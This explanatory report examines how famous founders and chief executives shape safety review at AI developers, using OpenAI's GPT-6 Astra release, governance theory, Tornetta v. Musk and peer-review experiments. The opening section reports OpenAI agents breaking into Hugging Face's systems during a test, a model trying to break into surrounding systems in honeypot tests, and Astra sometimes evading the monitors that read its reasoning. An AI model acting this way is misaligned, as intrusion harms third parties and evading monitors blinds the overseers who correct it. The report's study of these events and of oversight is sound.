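# How founders and public figureheads influence safety decisions inside AI developers

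## Who decides on safety in an AI company

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train large AI models and sell or give away access to them. Someone at each company has to judge how dangerous a new model might be and decide what to do about it. Many of the people who make the final decision are famous. They founded the company, or the public and investors associate the company with them, and some of the staff joined because of them. It is hard to discuss in the abstract whether this status changes how closely colleagues and directors examine their safety decisions, so this section starts with one decision and the people who took part in it.

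### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI staff tested an unfinished version of GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release on September 3, 2026, and found it so strong at coding and hacking that they could not rule out a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written rules for judging and limiting severe risks from its models, a model is critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet tighter security requirements and continued testing.

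OpenAI published the results in *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before the release. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into the training data, staff built a second set from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

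With the model's capabilities established, release depended on whether its safeguards were good enough, and those results were more mixed. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. With production safeguards off, Sol tried to break in in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A person has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable, because no benchmark can settle it.

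Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. Before that decision, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and gives advice. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or narrower terms of release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision afterward, and the board may reverse it.

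Under that procedure, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or his delegate approved Astra. *Path to Astra* uses "we believe" and does not name the person who approved it. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but in November *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described the final decision as Altman's or his delegate's. Outsiders therefore know very little about the final approval, although they know a good deal about the tests.

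Whoever approved Astra's release was also choosing among several possible ways to release it. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest hacking abilities.

### Safety decisions other than release

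A safety decision is any choice to train, test, release, restrict or withdraw a model, or to fund the work that makes it safe. Much of this happens out of public view. Releases get the most attention because they have a date and an announcement.

The first safety decisions concern training. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives that incident and the early findings on Astra as the reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. The company stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and restarted one large run only on August 28. Whether employees may use a model before the public does is a separate decision. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model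 stays within the limits people set for it, before staff can use the models widely.

Decisions about testing determine how much evidence everyone else will see. The Preparedness Framework distinguishes quick automated tests, which staff can repeat for every new version, from slower "deep dives" that may involve human experts. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it judges that a release warrants it and if good testers are available. When a reviewer receives little evidence, the reason may be that someone earlier decided to test lightly.

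Companies also set product limits, which define what a released model will and will not do for its users. For example, OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Such limits can fall outside the procedure for severe risks. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion from the Preparedness Framework to its general policies on model behaviour and use, where the framework's rules on SAG review do not apply.

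The last kind of decision concerns staff and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that the company was also increasing the computing power it devotes to understanding how its models reason. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for these resources. Outsiders can easily miss such a budget decision, because a safety team with too few people or machines can fail even if no one rejected a safety measure.

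### Formal power and standing

A leader can get their way on any of these decisions through formal power or through standing. Formal power is what votes, board seats and written rules allow a person to decide. Standing is the trust, fame and loyalty a person has apart from those rules. The two are hard to separate because leaders usually have both, but they briefly conflicted at OpenAI in November 2023. The board used its formal power to dismiss Altman. No rule gave him a way to reinstate himself, but he was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were on their way out.

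"Figurehead" here means a person whom the public, staff or investors identify with the company, whether or not they founded it. Founders often have votes as well as fame. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026, and its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although an independent trust can appoint four of the seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reports. But founders do not always control their companies. Altman co-founded OpenAI, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business he runs. A hired figurehead typically has a formal position and a reputation but few votes. They may also lack the founder's history with the early staff and first investors, who are the people most likely to side with a leader against a board.

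Nine people come up again and again in the evidence:

- Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and is its chief executive.
- Greg Brockman, another co-founder, is OpenAI's president.
- Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder and for years OpenAI's chief scientist, sat on the board that dismissed Altman and later started a company called Safe Superintelligence.
- Mira Murati joined OpenAI as an employee, rose to chief technology officer, stood in as chief executive when the board dismissed Altman, and afterwards founded Thinking Machines Lab.
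- Dario Amodei left a senior research post at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, which he runs.
- Elon Musk was among OpenAI's founders and first funders, and later set up a rival, xAI, which makes the Grok models.
- Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now Meta, and controls it through super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones.
- Sergey Brin co-founded Google, holds super-voting shares in its parent company, and has come back from semi-retirement to work on its AI models.
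- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google in 2014, and leads what is now Google DeepMind.

Brin and Hassabis are both founders with a great deal of standing, but they hold different kinds of formal power. Brin has shareholder votes but no executive post, while Hassabis's formal power comes from the executive post his employer gave him.

### Shielding

Shielding happens when a prominent person's decision gets less scrutiny than it would if a less prominent person had made it. The second case is always hypothetical.

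Nothing published indicates that the SAG endorsed the release of Astra after one short meeting, but even if it had, that alone would not show shielding. One would also need to know how long the group would have spent on the same release, with the same test results, at the request of an unknown product manager. It might have spent no longer, because the tests were convincing. Formal power could also explain a short meeting, since the framework lets any chief executive, famous or obscure, decide without the group, and people may put less effort into advice that binds nobody. Or the reviewers may have trusted a leader who had been right before, which would count as shielding but might still be a sensible use of their time.

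The known cases are also a poor sample of how often a person's standing gets a decision through, because outsiders mostly hear about decisions that went wrong or started a quarrel. If a founder proposed something risky and colleagues informally talked them out of it, there is probably no record.

Better evidence would come from comparing how one company handles similar proposals from different people, or how it applies the same review procedure before and after a change of leader. A document in which a reviewer cites the leader's wishes as the reason for skipping a step would also help. An experiment that randomly varies whose name is on a proposal can provide stronger evidence.

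A leader's standing can support caution as well as recklessness. A leader whom staff and investors trust can delay a profitable product and keep the job, where a hired manager might lose it. Anthropic's founders could use their votes to resist shareholder pressure for either a faster or a slower release. A public promise from a famous person can also invite scrutiny. Altman said in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, and when the company announced its programme two months later, outside researchers compared it with what he had said. Colleagues may also shield a founder's cautious decision from criticism, accepting a wish to withhold a model on evidence they would have challenged in anyone else's memo.

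### What a working review needs

Internal review is the examination of a safety decision by people in the company other than the person who wants it. It works only if the reviewers have the information they need, are willing to object, have the authority to stop the decision, and can make the objection last.

OpenAI's new outside assessors illustrate how limited access to information can hinder safety reviewers. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), staff from four organisations will work as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts an assessor, the assessor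 must involve the company before they can discuss anything substantive. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Internal reviewers have much the same lack of information if they see only what the launch team chose to write up.

People who know about a risk may still be unwilling to raise it. A SAG member who has read that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors might think this is reason enough to wait, but say nothing because the chief executive has already promised customers a date. SAG members serve one-year terms, and the leadership they advise decides whether to reappoint them. This gives them some incentive to keep quiet, though it does not show that any member has done so. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, similarly worries that directors who sit on both the Foundation's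 board and the company's may be dazzled by the prospect of profit. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has limited authority by design. The company's leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more authority. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

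OpenAI's board had the information, will and authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but its decision lasted only four days. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weaker evidence about safety reviews than about whether a board can enforce its decisions. A company can also undermine a reviewer's objection less visibly, by rewriting the rule that the reviewer relied on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the safety rules that AI developers publish, found that commitments have sometimes weakened over time without clear justification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers the company's legal duties, provides partial protection by requiring OpenAI to present material changes to that document to the SSC and publish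 the reasons.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

Theory can explain why reviewers might defer to a famous leader, and experiments can show that people do so under controlled conditions, but neither can establish what happened in a particular meeting at OpenAI or Meta. Studies of founder-led companies in other industries have large samples, but an AI release may differ in important ways from an acquisition or an accounting decision.

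Written rules are good evidence of who holds formal power, but not of how they use it. The same study of safety frameworks concluded that developers keep discretion at key decision points and that most lack independent oversight of safety decisions. Test results come from the companies' own reports, and the companies choose what to include. They sometimes correct these reports. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

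Sworn testimony comes from people who were present at the events they describe and who risk a perjury charge if they lie, though they may misremember or have a stake in the outcome. Press reports can cover material that no court has requested, often through anonymous sources. Employees who speak publicly know the culture at first hand, but they are a self-selected group, and many of those who stay at the company own shares in it.

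Court filings need particular care because they look official but present one side's allegations. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, from CBS News, reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has made an extensive effort to understand and address such behaviour in its models. It is for the court to decide whether the state's allegation is true.

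The most direct evidence about a check is a record of its use. OpenAI reported in an update on its safety practices that the SSC had reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for o1, an earlier model. The committee evidently received information about the model, which meets one of the four conditions. If the committee wanted to stop a release and the chief executive wanted to go ahead, that disagreement would test the other three.

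## Theories of how a leader's standing shields decisions from scrutiny

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to halt a release that the chief executive wants. Its members might not use it, because they trust his judgement more than their own or because they fear what the company would lose if he left. Sociologists, psychologists and legal scholars have studied both motives, mostly without considering AI. Their theories help predict which of the four conditions of a working review will fail when the person under review is famous.

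### Why followers defer

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber gave three reasons why people accept orders as legitimate. They may obey because a valid rule gives someone an office, because custom has always put such a person in charge, or because they believe that this particular person has extraordinary gifts. Weber called the last of these charismatic authority. It begins when a leader shows a sign of a gift, such as a victory or a prophecy that comes true. Followers who recognise the gift see obedience as their duty. The leader then picks assistants for their devotion rather than their qualifications, and gives them tasks instead of offices with fixed powers. The leader can also replace an old rule by announcing a new one.

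Weber's account bears mainly on the reviewers' authority. In a rule-bound organisation, a reviewer can tell the chief executive that a policy forbids something, and the policy counts because the chief executive's own powers come from the same rules. A reviewer whose position depends on a charismatic leader has no such rules to cite. No AI company fits Weber's pure type, since they all have bylaws, contracts and committees. But a company can have all the rules of a bureaucracy and also a staff who joined to follow its founder, and it may take a serious dispute to find out whether they feel bound by the rules or by the founder.

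Weber thought charismatic authority was fragile. The leader has to keep proving himself, and followers drift away if he goes too long without success. Those who depend on him for their livelihoods therefore try to turn his personal authority into something permanent, such as a hereditary title or a system of offices. Weber called this the routinisation of charisma.

Weber had prophets and warlords in mind, but *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (Hollander, 1958) described a process that could operate in any committee. Hollander, a social psychologist, wanted to explain why groups seem to choose leaders who uphold their norms, yet let those leaders break and change them. His answer was that the two things happen at different times. A new member who conforms and does good work builds up "idiosyncrasy credit", a stock of others' favourable impressions. Charm and a reputation outside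 the group add to it. Each departure from what the group expects uses some of it up. Members with plenty of credit can deviate without punishment, but anyone whose credit runs out is no longer really a member.

In a footnote, Hollander suggested that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation. If so, credit would protect a founder in two ways. Suppose a founder and a newly hired product manager each open a model to the public before the safety team has finished testing it. The founder starts with more credit and loses less of it for the same breach. Colleagues may know the rule and notice the founder's violation, yet not feel that it calls for a complaint. Reviewers would then be unwilling to object even though nobody had threatened them.

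Hollander also argued that leaders can depart from expectations that apply to every member, but have much less freedom to depart from those attached to their own role. If employees think that guarding against dangerous releases is the founder's particular duty, a founder who skips a test may lose credit quickly. Hollander also pointed out that in a group that values innovation, a leader who takes a passive and apparently safe course may lose status. So the same goodwill could let a founder delay a launch at one company and rush one at another. People also have separate credit in each group they belong to, so a founder can have a lot of it with investors and very little with safety researchers.

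### Fame, connections and silence

Most directors and investors see less of a chief executive's work than the members of Hollander's groups see of one another's, and they learn about it partly from journalists. Mathew Hayward, Violina Rindova and Timothy Pollock built a theory on this in *Believing One's Own Press* (2004). A company does well for many reasons, including its staff, its market and luck, but journalists want a story about a person, so they credit the chief executive, especially if he behaves in a distinctive and consistent way. Once enough of them do this, he becomes a celebrity. He may then come to believe the coverage, grow overconfident, and commit himself further to the kind of action that made him famous.

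Directors deciding whether to accept a chief executive's word about a new model would like to know how often his earlier judgements were right, and how much of that was skill. Coverage that leaves out luck and the engineers' work makes his record look better than it was. The chief executive has the same inflated record in mind and may see no need for further tests. Cautious leaders can presumably make the same mistake. Someone who became famous for warning about AI might trust their next warning too much.

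A leader's reputation also brings allies outside the company. In *Power in Top Management Teams* (1992), Sydney Finkelstein listed four sources of an executive's power. Structural power comes from rank, ownership power from shares or from being a founder or a founder's relative, and expert power from skill at handling what the company depends on. Prestige power comes from reputation and connections among elites outside the company, which Finkelstein measured with indicators such as seats on other boards and degrees from elite universities. A company needs money, supplies and goodwill from outsiders, who believe a prestigious executive, and colleagues learn to give weight to someone who can secure that support. Structural power is close to what this report calls formal power, while expert and prestige power belong to standing.

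Prestige can help a leader overcome a safety objection by drawing in powerful people from outside the company. Suppose a safety committee votes to hold back a model. A well-connected chief executive can call the main investor, the largest supplier of computing power and a government minister. Within two days, the committee is defending its vote against people who have never seen its evidence. An executive without those connections would have to reopen the argument inside the company.

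Many objections never reach a vote. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, in *Organizational Silence* (2000), traced this to managers' fears and beliefs. Senior managers often dislike negative feedback, and they may assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers tend to centralise decisions, neglect formal channels for criticism from below, and react badly when criticism arrives anyway. As employees talk to one another about these experiences, they come to share a belief that raising problems is pointless and risky, which Morrison and Milliken called a climate of silence. Employees' unwillingness to object then leaves the people at the top poorly informed, since they hear few complaints and may take that as agreement.

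This theory does not require a leader to be famous. Employees find it easier to believe that management knows best when the manager has been publicly proven right, but an obscure, touchy department head can also keep them quiet. Silence among employees at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that a leader's standing shields decisions from scrutiny, unless those employees speak up more readily about the decisions of less prominent people.

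### The irreplaceable chief executive

Corporate lawyers used to explain weak boards by the directors' incentives. The chief executive had helped to choose the directors, scattered shareholders paid little attention, and a director who made trouble could lose a comfortable seat. Reformers responded by making directors more independent and shareholders more powerful. In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) argue that such reforms may achieve little where investors believe that only one person can produce the company's success. Their argument applies even if that belief is false, as long as it is common.

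When investors think that a chief executive's vision drives the business, a loyal director they elected has reason to doubt her own objections to his decisions. Even if she is sure she is right, she may judge that alienating him would harm the company more than his bad idea would. Hamdani and Kastiel imagine a nominating committee that finds a promising board candidate whom the chief executive strongly dislikes. The committee may give way because it supposes that he knows better, or because a disgruntled star would harm the company more than the candidate would help it.

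Shareholders can find themselves in the same position. Reed Hastings ran Netflix while owning only 1.79% of its shares. In 2013, 73% of the votes favoured a proposal to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, both of which he held. The vote was not binding and Netflix ignored it. Between 2013 and 2020, 25 governance proposals won majorities there. Shareholders voted against some of the other directors but kept re-electing Hastings, and the company agreed to a more standard structure only after its share price fell sharply in early 2022. At Oracle, most shareholders voted against Larry Ellison's pay six years in a row but re-elected him to the board by wide margins at the same meetings.

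Several leading AI developers took most of their money from a few expert investors while they were private. Hamdani and Kastiel doubt that such investors are any tougher on a company's leader. They note that concerns about Travis Kalanick's conduct as head of Uber began in 2014, but its investors, who had seats on the board, seriously questioned his leadership only in 2017, and some were still defending him that year. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman attributes such failures to other causes, namely conflicts among venture capitalists and their wish to keep a founder-friendly reputation, which would weaken oversight even if nobody thought the founder irreplaceable.

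The power that Hamdani and Kastiel describe lasts only while investors have faith in the leader, and it excuses only as much damage as they think the leader is worth. If investors credit a chief executive with 5% of the company's value, they will put up with misconduct until they expect it to cost more than that. The share price of Papa John's, an American pizza chain, fell by about 30% in nine months, partly because of controversy over its founder's remarks. The company then removed his picture from its advertising and adopted a defence against a takeover by him, although he owned almost 30% of the shares.

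That limit offers little reassurance about AI safety, because investors compare the leader's worth with the harm to the company. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that shareholders who profit from a star's leadership are likely to tolerate harm to third parties if it does not greatly reduce the firm's value. A model that helps criminals attack a hospital, for example, may harm the patients far more than it harms the developer. A non-profit parent like OpenAI's, or an independent trust like Anthropic's, could in principle weigh such harm differently, although its members may also believe that the company cannot do without its leader.

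Hamdani and Kastiel's theory excludes leaders who hold a majority of the votes. Their example is Mark Zuckerberg, who would be just as hard to remove if investors thought him mediocre.

### Tornetta v. Musk

A Delaware court considered the idea of the superstar chief executive in a case about pay. In 2018 the electric-car maker Tesla granted Elon Musk, its chief executive, share options worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met a series of targets. Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued. Judges in Delaware, where Tesla was then incorporated, normally leave executive pay to the board. But if the recipient controls the company, the defendants may have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Musk owned only 21.9% of the shares, so the case depended on whether he controlled Tesla by other means.

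In *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, McCormick (2024), the senior judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, held that Musk controlled Tesla, at least for the pay deal in dispute. She gave some weight to his shares, since at a typical turnout he could win a vote if the holders of about one in three other shares sided with him. She gave more weight to his influence over managers and directors. He was founder, chair and chief executive, and she called him "the paradigmatic 'Superstar CEO'", a term from Hamdani and Kastiel. She found that three of the eight directors were beholden to him because of their ties, and that the others acted as if they were.

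That last finding rested largely on the directors' testimony. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the committee that was supposed to bargain with Musk, said, "We were not on different sides of things." Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Musk changed the timetable or the terms just before six of the ten meetings about the plan. According to McCormick, the directors never asked whether Tesla needed the plan to keep Musk. The shares he already owned gained more than $10 billion for every $50 billion that Tesla gained in value, and he had made clear that he did not intend to leave.

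The trial concerned a pay award rather than a safety decision, but it also produced evidence that Tesla's board made little use of its formal authority in routine oversight. After a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, Tesla had a committee with duties concerning Musk's public statements. The committee did not review his tweets, and Robyn Denholm, a director, was unsure at trial whether it was meeting its obligations. When Musk asked roughly 50 Tesla engineers to help him assess the engineering staff of Twitter, which he had just bought, no director challenged the decision.

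The same court had reached a different conclusion about Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company of which Musk was chair and largest shareholder. Another judge, Joseph Slights, found serious flaws in the process but held that the deal was fair. The board had rejected several of Musk's demands, and Denholm had acted as a buffer between him and the directors with conflicts of interest. Musk had much the same standing in 2016 as in 2018, so standing alone cannot explain why the directors resisted him over SolarCity and cooperated with him over his pay. Whether someone involved treated the matter as a negotiation also seems to have mattered.

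Musk and the other defendants argued that shareholders had given up about 6% of the company in exchange for $600 billion of growth, and would have paid nothing if he had failed. Tesla held another shareholder vote on the grant in June 2024, and holders of most of the disinterested shares approved it again. That December, McCormick refused to change her ruling. According to Legal Dive, she said the defendants could not reverse a verdict with evidence they had created after the trial. She also found that Tesla had given shareholders misleading information before the second vote, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation*.

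On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the whole grant and awarded Tornetta $1, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*. The court reversed only the remedy. Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* explains that the justices could have rejected the finding of control but chose a "narrower path" because they disagreed about liability. They held that a court may cancel such a deal only if it can return everyone to where they started, and cancellation would have left Musk unpaid for his work. A lawyer on the winning side told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the (Past) Week*, that taking back the award while shareholders kept the gains had been inequitable. The package was by then worth about $140 billion.

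CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) writes that the justices left intact the finding of a conflicted approval process, while Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* stresses that they did not address whether Musk was a controlling shareholder. Both are right, since the justices neither overturned nor endorsed the findings. Delaware's legislature had meanwhile narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. Since March 2025, someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board must have at least a third of the votes and managerial authority to count as one, so Musk, with 21.9%, would not qualify.

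Hamdani and Kastiel had themselves seen problems with a legal test based on stardom. No clear line separates a superstar from a good chief executive, and a judge reviewing a superstar's pay may have to estimate what that person's vision is worth. They also cite two former justices of Delaware's Supreme Court and another expert, who object that a person can be essential to a company's success without controlling it. *Tornetta* is strong evidence that one group of directors did not bargain with one superstar, but weaker evidence about stardom itself, because Musk also had a large block of shares and old friends on the board.

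### An illustration: when does a board overrule its leader?

People may defer to a leader because opposing the leader could hurt them, or because they trust what the leader says. The theories combine these two reasons, but a small calculation with invented numbers can separate them.

A board is deciding whether to block a release that the chief executive wants. Let *p* be the chance that the release does serious harm and *H* the cost of that harm. Let *q* be the chance that the leader and key staff leave if the board overrules them, and *L* the loss if they do. The board overrules when

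p · H > q · L

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *q · L / H*.

Suppose *H* = 100 and *L* = 40. An ordinary hired manager would probably accept the board's decision, so let *q* be 0.05. The threshold is then 0.05 × 40 / 100, or 2%, and the board blocks any release with a higher chance of serious harm. If the leader is instead a figurehead whose staff might leave with him, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023, setting *q* at 0.6 raises the threshold to 24%. The board would therefore block a release with a 10% chance of serious harm if the manager proposed it but allow it if the figurehead did, although the directors think it equally dangerous in both cases.

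Now add trust. The directors start out thinking that there is a 30% chance of serious harm. The leader tells them that the model is safe. They assume that he would say so 90% of the time if it were true, but they also have to consider how often he would say so if it were false. Call that *f*. By Bayes' rule, the chance of harm after his assurance is

(0.3 × f) / (0.3 × f + 0.7 × 0.9)

A trusting board puts *f* at 20%, which gives 0.06 / 0.69, or about 9%. A sceptical board puts it at 80%, which gives 0.24 / 0.87, or about 28%. The sceptical board learns almost nothing from his statement, because it expected him to make it either way.

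| | Trusting board: about 9% risk | Sceptical board: about 28% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hired manager: threshold 2% | Overrules | Overrules |
| Figurehead: threshold 24% | Lets the release go ahead | Overrules |

Trust changes the outcome only in the second row, where overruling the leader has serious drawbacks. With these figures, it matters when *q* is between about 22% and 69%. Below that range both boards overrule the leader, and above it both give way, even the sceptical one. If *q* is above 75%, the leader does not need to offer an assurance, because the threshold is then higher than the 30% the directors started with.

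The trusting board's estimate of 9% is right if the leader gives false assurances only 20% of the time. But the directors may assume 20% when the true rate is closer to 80%, and the flattering press coverage that Hayward and his co-authors describe could cause such an error. To estimate *f* properly, a board would need a record of the leader's past assurances and how they turned out. It would also need a realistic estimate of *q*, which a leader has an incentive to exaggerate. According to McCormick, Tesla's directors never asked how likely Musk was to leave.

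The result also depends on whose losses the board counts. If half of the harm falls on outsiders and the directors ignore that half, *H* drops to 50 and both thresholds double, to 4% and 48%. Even the sceptical board then lets the figurehead's release go ahead. Preparing a successor lowers the threshold because it reduces *L*. The calculation leaves out a lot, including the revenue lost in a delay and the possibility that a blocked model does harm anyway after a rival builds something similar. Both would also count against overruling a hired manager, so they would raise the threshold without shielding anyone in particular.

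### The case for protecting a founder's control

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend one form of a leader's ability to resist objections. They consider an entrepreneur with an "idiosyncratic vision", a belief about how to earn unusually high returns that investors do not share or cannot check. Even honest and attentive investors may be wrong about such a plan, because the evidence that would persuade them does not exist yet. If they can replace the founder, they may end the project too early. A founder who foresees this may refuse to sell shares to the public or may pursue something easier to explain.

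Control solves the problem by letting the founder decide how and when to carry out the plan. Investors take the risk that the founder is mistaken in return for a share of the profits proportional to what they own. Courts still have to protect investors from a founder who diverts the company's money. On this view, a founder who insists on control need not be trying to get rich at the investors' expense, and both sides can gain.

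The argument fits a cautious founder well. Early tests might convince a founder that a finished model is too dangerous to sell, but fail to convince shareholders. The next quarter's accounts would show the cost of waiting but not any accident that waiting had prevented, so shareholders with the power to dismiss the founder might do so.

Control would equally protect a founder who was wrongly confident that a model was safe. Goshen and Hamdani's reasoning depends on investors agreeing to bear the losses from the founder's errors and paying a share price that reflects them. It is less persuasive in this case because the people injured by an unsafe model have made no such agreement.

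In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel oppose letting founders keep voting control indefinitely. They accept for the sake of argument that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it first sells shares to the public, but they argue that this advantage tends to shrink as markets change, founders age, and some pass their votes on to heirs. Many founders also sell shares while keeping their votes, so they bear less and less of the cost of their own bad decisions.

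Bebchuk and Kastiel do not expect founders to give up control voluntarily once it has become harmful. As a hypothetical example, suppose that new leadership would add $1 billion to a company's value and that the founder owns 10% of the shares. The founder would gain $100 million by stepping aside. If being in charge is worth $200 million to him in pay, status and enjoyment, he will stay, and the other shareholders will miss out on $900 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a "sunset" clause, which ends the founder's extra votes after a fixed number of years unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Hamdani and Kastiel report that the share of American companies with such clauses, among those that went public with two classes of shares, rose from 26% in 2017 to 47% in 2020.

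Hamdani and Kastiel also question whether a superstar needs extra votes to pursue a long-term plan. Investors who believe in a founder will leave him alone anyway, as Netflix's did with Hastings. The extra votes become useful once investors lose that belief. Founders get these votes when they seem indispensable, usually at or before the company's initial public offering, and keep them afterwards. This resembles what Weber called routinisation, because a founder's standing, which failure would have worn away, becomes formal power that survives failure.

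A sunset clause could improve safety or harm it. It would eventually allow shareholders to remove a reckless founder, but also a cautious one, and Hamdani and Kastiel give reasons to think that shareholders pay too little attention to harm to others. Both sides of this debate are asking whether shareholders should be able to remove a founder, but a founder who is protected from shareholders doesn't have to be protected from safety reviewers too. A founder could hold a permanent majority of the votes and still, under the company's own rules, need a safety committee's consent to release a model.

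## Experiments and studies of other companies

Giving reviewers the same proposal under different names and comparing their verdicts could show whether they shield a prominent colleague. Academic peer review is a similar setting, because a referee looks for faults in someone else's work and advises an editor whether to accept it. Several research groups have run this test on working journal referees. Others have studied when people in small teams and hospitals speak up, or compared the results of companies under different kinds of chief executive.

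### The same work under different names

In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues used a finance paper that two of them had written together. One was Vernon Smith, who had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations. The other was Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so referees had no reason to favor either because of his employer.

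The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Each invitation named Smith, Inoua or neither. Referees who accepted an invitation without a name received a manuscript that carried Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Their 313 reports are the cleanest evidence, because the author's name could not have affected who agreed to review. Referees also could not look the paper up, because it was not yet online.

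| Name on the manuscript | Referees who advised rejection | Referees who advised acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The journal normally doesn't publish a paper it has rejected, but it eventually published 93% of the manuscripts that got past the first round in recent years.

The previous section gave two reasons for deferring to a leader, fear of the consequences and trust in what the leader says. Fear can hardly explain these results. Smith would never learn who had reviewed him, so referees could not win his favour with a kind report or provoke him with a harsh one. Probably few of them knew him personally. Huber and colleagues think that referees who knew Smith's earlier work assumed the new paper was good too, which psychologists call a halo effect.

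Some of that trust may be reasonable, because a referee can't check everything and a long record of sound research is evidence that an author collected and reported the data properly. But the name also affected judgements that referees could make from the paper alone. More than half of those who saw Smith's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with about a third of those who saw no name and about a fifth of those who saw Inoua's. Referees also rated the figures and tables more highly under Smith's name. Widely cited referees were no less affected than the others.

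Of the researchers who replied, 39% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, against 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. Prominence therefore attracted more reviewers but made them less critical. Reviewers who knew the paper was by Inoua when they agreed to read it were also milder than those who learned his name later. This made up for part of his disadvantage, and the remaining gap between his results and those of the fully anonymous version was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. If AI companies work in a similar way, the number of people who reviewed a founder's proposal would be a poor measure of how hard they looked for problems.

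The experiment used one paper and one pair of authors. The two names may also suggest different national origins, so fame may not explain the whole gap. The referees knew that their reports would be used in a study of peer review, but not what it was testing.

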